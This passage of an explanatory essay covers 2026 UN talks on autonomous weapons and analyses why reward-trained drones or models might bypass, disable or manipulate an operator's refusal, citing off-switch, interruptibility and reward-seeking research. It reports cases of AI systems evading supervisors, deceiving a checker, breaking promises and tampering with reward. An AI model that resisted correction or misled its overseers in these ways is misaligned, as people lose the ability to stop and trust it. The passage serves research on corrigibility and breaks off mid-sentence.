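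This does not put every learned weapon under the ban, because the ban concerns effects, which depend on the surroundings as well as the software. LOCAAS had readable rules, but its long search still worried defence leaders. A poorly understood drone over an empty stretch of sea may have fairly predictable effects. The Red Cross's limits on place and time therefore make up for some ignorance of the software, but they do not make the drone hold fire within those limits when a person refuses to authorise a strike.

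### The text that the experts agreed in September 2026

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The expert group met for 30 days over three years to draft elements of an instrument, without settling whether it would be a treaty.

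It officially adopted the elements on 4 September 2026, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 4 September shows that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recommended that delegates stop the clock, a diplomatic practice in which a meeting runs past its deadline but the official date stays the same.

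In den Bosch summarised the result a few days later at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, according to its automatic transcript. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirm that humanitarian law applies to it. They require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them. They also include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

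The requirement therefore ties control to compliance, so a government that believes its weapon can comply with little supervision could argue that little is needed. The word order may also matter. The ICRC described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control", while speakers in September referred to "control and human judgment", where "human" might apply only to the judgment. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the adopted text as requiring both the control and the judgment to be human.

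Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate told the United Nations meeting that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She also understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions within mission limits that a human has authorised beforehand. No other delegation objected at that session. The lack of objection does not make Türkiye's narrow interpretation the agreed meaning, but it shows that the consensus may commit a state to very little.

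The description of an autonomous weapon may also have a loophole. It lists "identify" alongside "select" and "engage", so a state might give a human a token part in one of the three and claim that its weapon falls outside the text. Sari had argued for dropping "identify" from the June draft.

The late deletions matter more for software trained on reward. On 3 September, In den Bosch softened a duty to ensure an understanding of the weapon into one to ensure that "it can be understood", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A commander might meet the softer duty without understanding the drone herself, as long as somebody could. Human Rights Watch says that the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development had been removed by the time the text was adopted. It blames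 insistence by certain states, including Russia and the United States.

Designers decide during development what the drone earns points for. A text that required predictable behaviour and covered development would have given critics some grounds to ask whether training had rewarded the drone for holding fire. The adopted text still provides for legal reviews of weapons, in which reviewers might ask this. But Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

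### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The convention's Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", as its president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

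Anews reports that the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, in a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published before the conference. The new mandate covers how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, as well as "other possible measures". The Red Cross describes its proposed ban on weapons that target people as an addition to existing law, so supporters of the ban may have to propose it as one of these other measures.

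Decision-making by consensus obscures how heavily opinion among states now favours negotiations. In September 2025, 42 states jointly declared that they were ready to negotiate. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty at the November conference. These are campaigners' counts of slightly different things, but they all indicate wide support for negotiating a treaty.

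The United Nations General Assembly, where a minority cannot block a vote, has gone further. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution approved by its First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, in a statement carried by Anews. The committee's 2025 resolution had asked only for completion of the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Neither resolution is binding, and "an instrument" does not necessarily mean a treaty.

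The Assembly could start its own treaty talks, an option campaigners have already raised. Something similar happened with landmines in 1997, when governments dissatisfied with the convention's rules on them concluded a separate ban that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could be much stricter but might not bind the states with the largest programmes.

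### Where the main states stand

| State | New binding rules | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed them in November | Wants the text to keep existing law apart from anything new |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for them | Important, but each state should choose its form |
| China | Supports developing rules by consensus | Drew a very narrow definition in 2018 |
| United Kingdom | Made no commitment to a treaty in September | Wants work grounded in humanitarian law |
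| Austria | Wants negotiations now | Humans must always remain in control |

Russia stated the opposing case most plainly in the United Nations debate after the September adoption. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full, and that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. This is a reasonable version of the second reading of Article 57, but if a state alone decides what counts as control, no one else can judge whether it has any. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying *The Guardian*, describes Russia as dragging out the November talks to prevent tighter limits. The same report lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one, even though Ukraine has strong reasons to want effective drones.

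In September, the United States made a more technical case, telling the United Nations meeting that the draft must state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not yet law. This is a fair demand of a text that uses the word "must" and covers states with different treaty obligations, though it is also an effective way to shorten the text. Britain also wanted a legally and operationally sound text, followed by a mandate that could win broad support. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. The November compromise falls somewhere between the British and Austrian positions.

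China supports new rules in principle, but its idea of what to prohibit is narrow. Its position paper of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. In 2022, China used much the same list for weapons it called "unacceptable".

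Most readers of the paper assume that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be on the list. If so, hardly any army would want a listed weapon. Engineers could take the example drone off the list by freezing its network before delivery, so that it stops learning, or by fitting a working off switch. China named continued learning and the lack of any means of termination as dangers, which many governments have not done. But its test is whether anyone can stop the weapon at all, so a drone that obeys nine refusals in ten would stay off the list.

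## Why might a system trained on reward work against an operator's refusal?

If a system earns points for each target it destroys, each refusal by the operator means it earns fewer, and training may favour behaviour that keeps refusals from taking effect. Neither the American directive nor the text agreed in Geneva requires designers to reward a weapon for holding fire.

The best-known version of this argument is a story about a simulated drone that killed its own operator, but no such simulation took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a conference in London in May 2023. He later said he had misspoken, and both he and the Air Force called it a thought experiment.

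### Hamilton's story

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* quotes the story. In it, the Air Force trains a drone to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gives the final go or no-go. The drone gets points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes tells it not to, so it kills the operator. The trainers then deduct points for killing the operator, so the drone destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders.

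The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, had published a summary of the talk, and the story spread quickly. On 2 June the society added Hamilton's correction that the scenario came from outside the military and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* reports that an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that any such simulation had happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) adds that Full Fact could not verify every simulation the Air Force or its partners may have run, and did not know where the thought experiment originated. But the only source for the event has withdrawn the claim, so the story is not evidence of how any drone behaves.

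Hamilton stood by the reasoning, saying that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) that it could have happened as Hamilton described. Each of them is right about some drones, and we can work out which ones.

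### Counting the points

Suppose a mission has ten targets worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses three of them. A drone that obeys destroys seven targets and scores 70. Suppose also that some act would stop the refusals from taking effect, but the drone would lose 5 points for the time and fuel it used. A drone that performs the act destroys all ten targets and scores 95.

The designers notice this and subtract 50 points for the act. The act now scores 45, which is less than obeying scores, so the penalty deters it. But another act that has the same effect and uses the same resources still scores 95 if nobody thought to penalise it. The trainers in Hamilton's story made this mistake when they penalised killing the operator but not destroying the tower.

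In general, if the operator refuses k targets worth r points each, the act costs c, and the penalty is p, then the act pays whenever

kr > c + p

In the example, the act gains the system 30 points and loses it 5, so it raises the total reward until the designers add the 50-point penalty, which brings the loss to 55. In practice, the act may fail or the penalty may not be applied. If the act works with probability q, and the scoring program detects and penalises it with probability d, it raises the reward on average whenever qkr > c + dp. In the example, an act that always works would still do so if the scoring program caught it only one time in three.

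The left side of the inequality also grows with the number of refusals:

| Targets refused | Obey | Act without a penalty | Act with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 45 |
| 3 | 70 | 95 | 45 |
| 5 | 50 | 95 | 45 |
| 6 | 40 | 95 | 45 |
| 9 | 10 | 95 | 45 |

The penalty stops working at six refusals. Designers who set it based on quiet missions could therefore find it too small when the enemy parks in a town and the operator refuses almost everything, so the incentive to bypass her is strongest when she has the most reason to refuse.

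*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reached a similar result in a more general model. A robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the act and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0 and the act is worth U. If the robot takes its reward as given and the human lets the act go ahead with probability π, waiting is worth πU, which is (1 − π)U less than acting when U is positive. With U at 10 points and a 30 per cent chance of refusal, the loss from waiting is 3 points per target, or 30 over ten targets, which is the left side of the inequality above.

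The model in *The Off-Switch Game* doesn't include what a system would lose by bypassing the human, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later work. The model is about shutdown, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that it fits any situation where a system can leave a decision to a human. A go/no-go gate is such a situation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that takes its reward as given has an incentive to work against a human's refusal unless the human is perfectly rational, meaning that she blocks an act only when its value is negative. The drone's operator may be perfectly sensible, but she isn't rational by the standard of the score, because refusing an attack on a radar forgoes 10 points.

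Designers could subtract points for dead civilians, so that the strikes the commander refuses usually score below zero. This would help, but probably not enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine can still have an incentive to disable its off switch, even when the human is perfectly rational, if the two see different things. Suppose the commander refuses a strike because an hour-old report puts refugees in the wood, while the drone's camera shows an empty clearing. Her refusal is reasonable, yet a drone scored on the real outcome would score higher by firing. A drone that overrides her whenever its own picture looks clear would be right in this case, but the next day it might hit a patrol that she knows about and the camera can't see.

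### What has to be true of the weapon

The arithmetic establishes which behaviour would score best. It doesn't establish that a drone can perform that behaviour or that training will find it. For the incentive to produce disobedience, the system needs:

- an available action that affects whether a refusal takes effect;
- enough experience in training to have come across that action, or enough foresight to work it out;
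- a reward that counts a destroyed target the same whether or not the operator authorised the strike.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal basis for the conditions about the action and the reward. It represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It proves that a diagram allows an incentive to control something if and only if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision to that thing and from there to the reward. In this case the thing is the gate, and cutting the path on either side of the gate removes the incentive to control it.

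The theorem doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so designers still need the inequality to tell whether a possible incentive is large enough to matter. They must also know where the diagram's arrows belong, because a diagram that leaves out a connection in the real hardware can't be used to prove anything about the weapon.

Shanahan is right about a drone whose actions cannot affect the approval gate. Suppose the learned policy only steers, and a separate launcher fires only when the commander's approval arrives over a link that the policy cannot affect. Then no sequence of turns will earn points for targets the commander has refused.

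The story also requires that the drone be able to fire without an operator's approval. Hamilton described a human who gives the final go/no-go, but his drone keeps firing when nobody is left to say "go". Either silence counted as consent, as it does under a veto rule, or the software could fire whatever the answer was. If the drone needed approval for each strike, cutting off the operator at the start of the mission would end the approvals as well as the refusals, and the drone would score −5. The War Zone noticed the same gap and asked whether the system could rewrite its own parameters. Under an approval rule, interfering would help the drone only if it made the firing mechanism treat a refusal as an approval, and there are probably fewer ways to do that than to stop a message from arriving.

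Limiting a drone to steering is less reassuring than it appears. A one-way attack drone strikes by steering into its target. Steering any drone also changes what its camera shows, which may affect how the commander answers. If some way of flying led her to refuse one target instead of three, the drone would score 90 while obeying every order, and training would favour that way of flying. In the diagram, the path to the reward now runs through her judgment. Everitt and colleagues give much the same analysis of the AI researcher Stuart Russell's worry about machines that manipulate their overseers.

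The condition about experience is easy to overlook because the arithmetic assumes that somebody has already found the act. In a simple model of training, a policy performs the act on a share p of its missions and obeys on the rest. A common family of methods, called policy gradient, then pushes it towards the act with a strength proportional to

p(1 − p) × (95 − 70)

If the policy performs the act on half its missions, this comes to 6.25. At one mission in a hundred it is about 0.25, and if the policy never performs the act it is zero, however many points the act would earn. If the act takes five unusual moves in a row, and the policy makes each by chance one time in a hundred, it will complete the whole sequence about once in ten billion attempts. If the simulation has no operator or link, and refusals just appear as messages, the policy has no such act to discover.

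A system that can predict the consequences of moves it has never made could find a sequence that gets around the operator's refusal without stumbling on it by luck. Hamilton's account, in which the drone "started realizing" that the operator was in the way, assumes something like this. Paul Scharre objected to that part. He told DefenseScoop that when reinforcement learning surprises people, the system has usually followed its directions literally or found a way to exploit its reward, rather than understood its situation and turned on its controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

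Pausing takes one button, and the program didn't need to understand what losing is to press it. If one simple action in a simulation happened to block refusals, a drone could learn it in the same way. Scharre's objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a drone would form an elaborate plan to get rid of the operator, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would learn a simple habit with a similar effect on her orders.

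If only authorised targets earn points, a drone that blocks the refusals and destroys all ten targets scores 70 − 5 = 65, less than the 70 it would score by obeying. Training may not build in this dependence on authorisation reliably, since a score based on approvals also rewards anything that produces more approvals. In its advice on reading "rogue AI" stories, IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, warns that unexpected behaviour often results directly from a choice by someone who designed or trained the system. In Hamilton's story, someone chose to give the drone points for targets that the operator had forbidden. The War Zone also asked why the designers docked points for attacking their own side when they could have made such attacks impossible.

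Shanahan said that the Pentagon's review process under Directive 3000.09 would have caught anything like this. It might, if the reviewers asked about the points used to train the drone. But a drone whose operator approves every target may count as semi-autonomous and so never be reviewed.

### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

In Hamilton's account, the drone kills the operator to get its points. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner disputed the assumption that a system trained on reward has reward as its goal. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot gets better at spotting rubbish and picking it up, but it doesn't necessarily come to value the button press.

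Turner's test is whether a system would reliably choose reward over finishing its task if it could have only one. He thought that trained systems generally would not. He disagreed with people who say that training must produce systems that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. He answered that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that chiefly aim to spread them. He also pointed out that the theorems guaranteeing the best-scoring behaviour do not apply to real systems, because no real system tries every action.

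This is a good objection to one step in the argument about the drone. We cannot conclude that a trained drone will perform an act just because the act would score 95. To predict that it will, we need to explain how training would reinforce the act.

Training on reward could lead a drone to block an operator's refusals even if the drone doesn't care about points. The policy-gradient formula includes the chance that the policy performs an act and the difference in score, but not the drone's goals. If an early policy happens to block refusals on a few missions, those missions score well, and training makes everything the drone did on them more likely, including the blocking. After enough repetitions, blocking could become a habit, like banking left before a dive.

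Turner's own account also allows for a drone that works against a refusal, though for a different reason. Suppose training has produced a drone that seeks to destroy radars and ignores points. A refusal would still keep it from destroying a radar, so removing the refusal would be useful to a drone that could foresee this. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally distinguishes incentive from intention. An incentive exists if the best policies would benefit from controlling something, whereas intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. The difference might matter a great deal to a court, but it would probably matter less to a commander whose refusal had just failed.

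*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why several rival theories all seem plausible. Some researchers expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward for its own sake, some expect a bundle of habits tied to particular situations, and some expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A system of any of these kinds could score well in training, so researchers cannot tell them apart by training score alone. The essay, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published, uses "motivation" broadly enough to include a tendency to close each bracket in a piece of code, so the word doesn't imply a coherent long-term goal.

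In a later essay, Turner separated two behaviours that people often call reward hacking. One is pursuing the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the score. The other, which he calls specification gaming, is finding an unintended way to do what the score measures. Blocking refusals in order to destroy more radars is specification gaming, which Turner agrees happens often in advanced models. So his objection was not about the kind of disobedience that matters most for a weapon.

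Turner has also given up his 2022 argument that a system would not know what reward was early in training, so training was unlikely to reinforce thoughts about it. Language models learn from text before reinforcement learning begins, and some of that text is about reward. He now considers the pursuit of reward more likely than before, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

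Others think he concedes too little. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, credits the pseudonymous writer Gwern with the view that a broad range of training methods make reward the target. One reason to take this view seriously is that a training method that does no planning can still produce a network that plans.

The best recent evidence comes from language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of a version on different sets of invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers. In one set the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in the other it rewarded honesty. Both copies then faced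 a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version depended far more on what it had learned about its grader. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that more training alone will make a system respect the people in charge of it. In coding tests about style, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

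The result does not refute Turner, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than he does. Their definition does not require tampering with the score, and it includes a model that pleases its grader to serve some other goal. They also accept his point that a model can act in high-scoring ways without any concept of reward. A small network that only flies a drone very likely has no beliefs about graders, so the plain account of reinforced habits applies to it. A language model directing drones from a command post is much closer to what Højmark and colleagues tested.

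The reason a weapon obeyed refusals in training matters once it leaves the simulator. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. For example, a flight network and a command-post model might both obey every refusal in training. In deployment, the flight network may go on obeying until one of its habits happens to keep a refusal from taking effect. The command-post model might have obeyed because it expected its grader to reward obedience. In a war there may be no grader, or the model may infer from the praise in its message traffic that destroyed radars are what counts.

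## Can training make a system accept a refusal?

Training can reduce, and sometimes remove, a system's incentive to get round a refusal, but each method researchers have proposed depends on an assumption that could fail in a weapon. Most of their work concerns shutdown, where a person presses a button and a machine stops for good. When a person refuses a strike, the drone loses only one target and flies on to the next, so not all the results about shutdown apply.

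### Points only for authorised strikes

The simplest repair is to give the drone its 10 points for a destroyed target only if the operator approved the strike. In the mission with ten targets and three refusals, evading her then stops paying, even if the drone is able to fire without approval:

| What the drone does | Score if every destroyed target counts | Score if only authorised targets count |
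|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 |
| Blocks the three refusals | 95 | 65 |
| Cuts off the operator from the start | 95 | −5 |
| Gets two more approvals, then obeys | 90 | 90 |

The system can now score more than 70 only by turning the operator's refusals into approvals, so its incentive has changed from evading her to influencing her.

Some of a drone's influence on its operator's decision is welcome, such as flying lower to get her a sharper picture. But the drone might also approach from the side where trees hide a farmhouse, or propose doubtful targets when she has the least time to look. Both kinds of behaviour lead to approval, so training rewards them equally.

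Whether training teaches a system to influence the operator's answers depends partly on how the operator is simulated. If she is a script that refuses three targets in ten at random, no manoeuvre changes her answers, so training cannot reinforce attempts to influence her. If her answers depend on the picture she sees, as a real operator's would, the system can influence them. But engineers know where the civilians are in a simulation, so they can deduct points for any approved strike that a fully informed operator would have refused. This is a good fix, but only for the dangers they thought to simulate.

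Penalising manipulation in general is harder. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argued that a penalty for deception gives a system a reason to find ways of affecting people's beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, when it would be better to build a toaster that doesn't overheat.

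Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ran a small experiment in which a supervisor's permission depended on what the supervisor saw. A system could do a real task, earning 2 points for honest work or 3 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The supervisor first ran the system's policy in a simulation, where the exploit earned 1 point and honest work earned nothing. If the policy used the exploit there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. The researchers trained one system with an evolution strategy, a method that tries out variants of a policy and favours those with the highest total scores. In all 100 runs, the system learned to work honestly in the simulation and use the exploit in the real task. This combination scored highest, so the policy did not need anything like a plan to deceive.

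### Learners that ignore an override

Two other algorithms in the same experiment used the exploit in both places. The supervisor kept aborting their real tasks, and they never learned to avoid being stopped. That failure to learn could be desirable in a weapon.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) explains how a system trained on reward can learn to avoid interruption. In its example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. Trips outside then yield about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners want the boxes carried in. This happens because the robot learns from the interruptions as if they were part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as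 a temporary replacement of the robot's own action and choosing a learning rule that ignores the replacement.

Two standard rules show the difference. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and "max" picks the best action available there. The other rule, Sarsa, moves it towards

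r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that actually comes next, including any action that the operator has imposed.

Suppose a drone can reach a target worth 10 points by a ridge or by a valley. On the ridge, the operator can override its launch, and she does so on three flights in ten. Her signal does not reach the valley, but that route uses more fuel, which deducts 2 points. Ignoring the discount factor γ, Sarsa values the ridge at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the valley at 10 − 2 = 8, so the drone learns to use the valley. Q-learning values the ridge at 10, because it uses the value of the best action there, launching, even though she sometimes overrides it. The drone therefore learns to use the ridge, where she can still stop a launch.

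Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa lacks this property but gains it with a small change to its update rule. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This counts against the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must come to resist interruption.

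*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of small test environments, followed earlier work in explaining why some algorithms resist being overridden and others don't. It attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following or about a better one. It also included a test in which an agent can disable its off switch by stepping on a button. Langlois and Everitt used that test to show that the explanation was wrong. Q-learning left the switch alone, but so did a variant of Sarsa that learns about its own policy while disregarding overrides. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled the switch. The behaviour depends on the quantity an algorithm optimises. An algorithm that evaluates a policy by the total reward it actually collects will take account of overrides, because overrides change that total.

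This is awkward for weapons because the policy-gradient methods commonly used to train control policies also learn from the rewards a policy actually collects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these methods as not safely interruptible, though engineers can sometimes modify them to be so. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method that searches directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible.

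The engineers also have to log a blocked launch as "hold". If an interlock silently blocks the launch but the training log still records "launch", launching on the ridge appears to earn 10 points seven times in ten. Q-learning then values the ridge at 7 and takes the valley, as Sarsa did.

The algorithms that left the off switch alone showed a related weakness in another test, where a system could drink whisky for a small reward but would then move at random. They drank the whisky because they also ignored how drunkenness would affect their later actions. A drone trained in this way might not learn to avoid damage to its own controls.

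A safely interruptible drone also doesn't accept a refusal the way a soldier does. It keeps trying to launch, and the override keeps stopping it. Nothing in its training has taught it to hold fire if the override fails. Langlois and Everitt see some benefit in this, because a system that triggers the override every time makes a bad reward easy to notice.

The proofs rely on conditions that are easier to meet in a simulator than on a test range. The learner must keep trying every action in every situation, and the operator's order to interrupt it must sometimes have no effect, with the chance that it works rising only gradually towards certainty. Those conditions would be dangerous with live missiles. The proofs also concern learners that keep a separate estimate for each situation and action, whereas what a neural network learns in one situation affects its estimates in many others.

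### A system that is unsure what its operator wants

Designers could make the drone treat a refusal as information rather than ignore it. This is the idea behind the off-switch game, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that takes its reward as given and one that tries to maximise value for the human but is uncertain what she values. They proved that if she is perfectly rational, the uncertain robot never does worse by waiting for her answer than by acting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad, because she will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is harmful.

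Suppose the drone puts the probability that a strike is right at 0.95, in which case it is worth 10 points, and the probability that it is wrong at 0.05, in which case it costs 20. Acting alone is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

Now suppose the operator errs at a rate e in either direction, refusing good strikes and approving bad ones. Waiting for her is worth

0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.05 × e × 20 = 9.5 − 10.5e

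The drone therefore defers only if e is below 1/10.5, or about 9.5 per cent, so it would not defer to an operator who gets one answer in ten wrong.

The threshold depends heavily on numbers that somebody has to choose or estimate:

| Probability that the strike is right | Loss if it is wrong | Value of acting alone | The drone defers if the operator's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 8.5 | 9.5% |
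| 99% | 20 | 9.7 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 200 | −0.5 | 48.7% |
| 99% | 200 | 7.9 | 16.8% |

A better camera makes the drone more confident and so less likely to defer to a human. A larger penalty for a mistake makes it more likely to defer. At 95 per cent confidence and a penalty of 200, not striking has a higher expected reward than striking without asking. The drone obeys only when obeying has the highest expected reward, because no rule requires it to obey.

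Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a general formula for a robot whose estimate of an act's value follows a normal distribution:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is what the robot gains by waiting, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its estimate, π′ is how steeply the human's chance of approval rises with the act's true value, and C is the event that she overrules its best guess. The robot gains by waiting if it is very unsure and her answers reflect the act's true value, but not if her refusals are unrelated to the act's merits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* argues that the assumptions behind the formula are usually unrealistic, and gives a solution for arbitrary beliefs and errors, in which the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

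Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an underconfident robot is ineffective, so making the drone artificially unsure would make it less useful. This loss of effectiveness grows with the number of options the drone has to choose from.

They also noted that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information. A drone has other sources. Suppose it could fly close enough to be certain whether the vehicle is a radar, losing 0.3 points by doing so. Taking the closer look and then deciding without the operator would be worth 9.5 − 0.3 = 9.2 points, which is better than deferring to an operator who is wrong more than about 3 per cent of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a further condition on the result, so whether a drone defers depends on what else it can find out as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

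Carey (2017) raises a more basic difficulty in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory to which the off-switch game belongs.) The system's uncertainty has to cover the mistake its programmers actually made. Suppose a sign error gives the drone 20 points for hitting a civilian bus instead of deducting them. Whether the vehicle is a radar or a bus, the drone now calculates that a strike will earn points, so no refusal can give it a reason to hold fire.

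Carey worked through a game of this kind. The system's reward function has a sign error in 10 per cent of cases, and, independently, its most tempting action actually loses 50 points in half of all cases. Both happen in 5 per cent of cases, and the system then assigns the action a value of 54 points and carries it out despite an instruction to shut down. Averaged over all cases, the resulting loss is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points that the human can gain in the best case.

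Hard-coding the system to shut down on command raised the human's expected score in the game to 0.9 points. But if the system could take a route where the command never applied, the losses returned. Carey concluded that a shutdown command should work even when the rest of the system is full of errors. He wanted a small module, simple enough to verify, that could override the system's actions, and a system with no incentive to remove it.

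Testing might catch a sign error, but subtler errors seem to be a problem too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) analyses methods that infer what people value from what they do. For a very wide class of assumptions about how people choose, it found no guarantee of a sound inference if the observed behaviour, or the system's model of how the world works, is off by even an arbitrarily small amount. An operator under fire surely departs from any simple model of choice by more than that. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result assumes a system that is already trying to serve the human's interests, and that building such a system is an unsolved problem. The result therefore doesn't apply to a drone that simply scores points for radars.

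### A limit on the average number of unauthorised launches

Designers could leave the operator's reasons out of it and simply limit how often the drone fires without approval. Engineers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. Training looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[N] ≤ d

where N is the number of unauthorised launches in a mission, E means the average over missions, and d is the limit.

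With d at 0.02, the constraint allows the drone 20 unauthorised launches in 1,000 missions but does not control which missions they fall in. All 20 could come in the 100 missions flown near a town, where the rate would be one in five. If striking refused targets increases reward, the best policy will generally use the whole allowance on the missions where those strikes earn the most reward.

A common way to train such a system is to subtract a penalty λ for each unauthorised launch, raising λ while the average number of these launches is above the limit and lowering it while the average is below. This improves on the 50-point penalty, which the designers had to guess. But the drone still gains reward by striking against orders if the target is worth more than λ. Suppose the operator refuses many radars worth 10 points each and, once in every 50 missions, a command post worth 50 points. If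 λ is 30, the drone leaves every refused radar alone and destroys every refused command post. It meets the limit exactly, but the operator's refusals have no effect on the most valuable targets.

Setting d to zero does prohibit unauthorised launches on paper, because their number cannot be negative and so averages zero only if they have no chance of happening. But training estimates that average from a finite number of simulated missions, and a policy that fires against orders once in ten million missions will probably show no violations. The penalty for violations may also have to rise without limit before the last ones disappear. And the constraint does not stop the system from influencing the operator, because a launch counts as authorised even if the operator saw a misleading picture and approved it hastily.

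Limits on averages make more sense for accidents, such as launches after the radio garbles a message. No design can eliminate these accidents, so it is more honest to state their rate than to claim they will never happen.

### Compensation for refused targets

A more elegant method is to give the drone as many points for obeying the operator's refusal as for destroying the target. If it earns 10 points either way, it scores 100 in the ten-target mission however many targets she refuses. Blocking her refusals would lower its score to 95. The 50-point penalty stopped working at six refusals, but this compensation works for any number because it grows with each refusal.

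The name for this is utility indifference, and the idea comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Soares and colleagues gave it a general form for shutdown. The system first takes an action a, and then people either press a button or don't. Its score is

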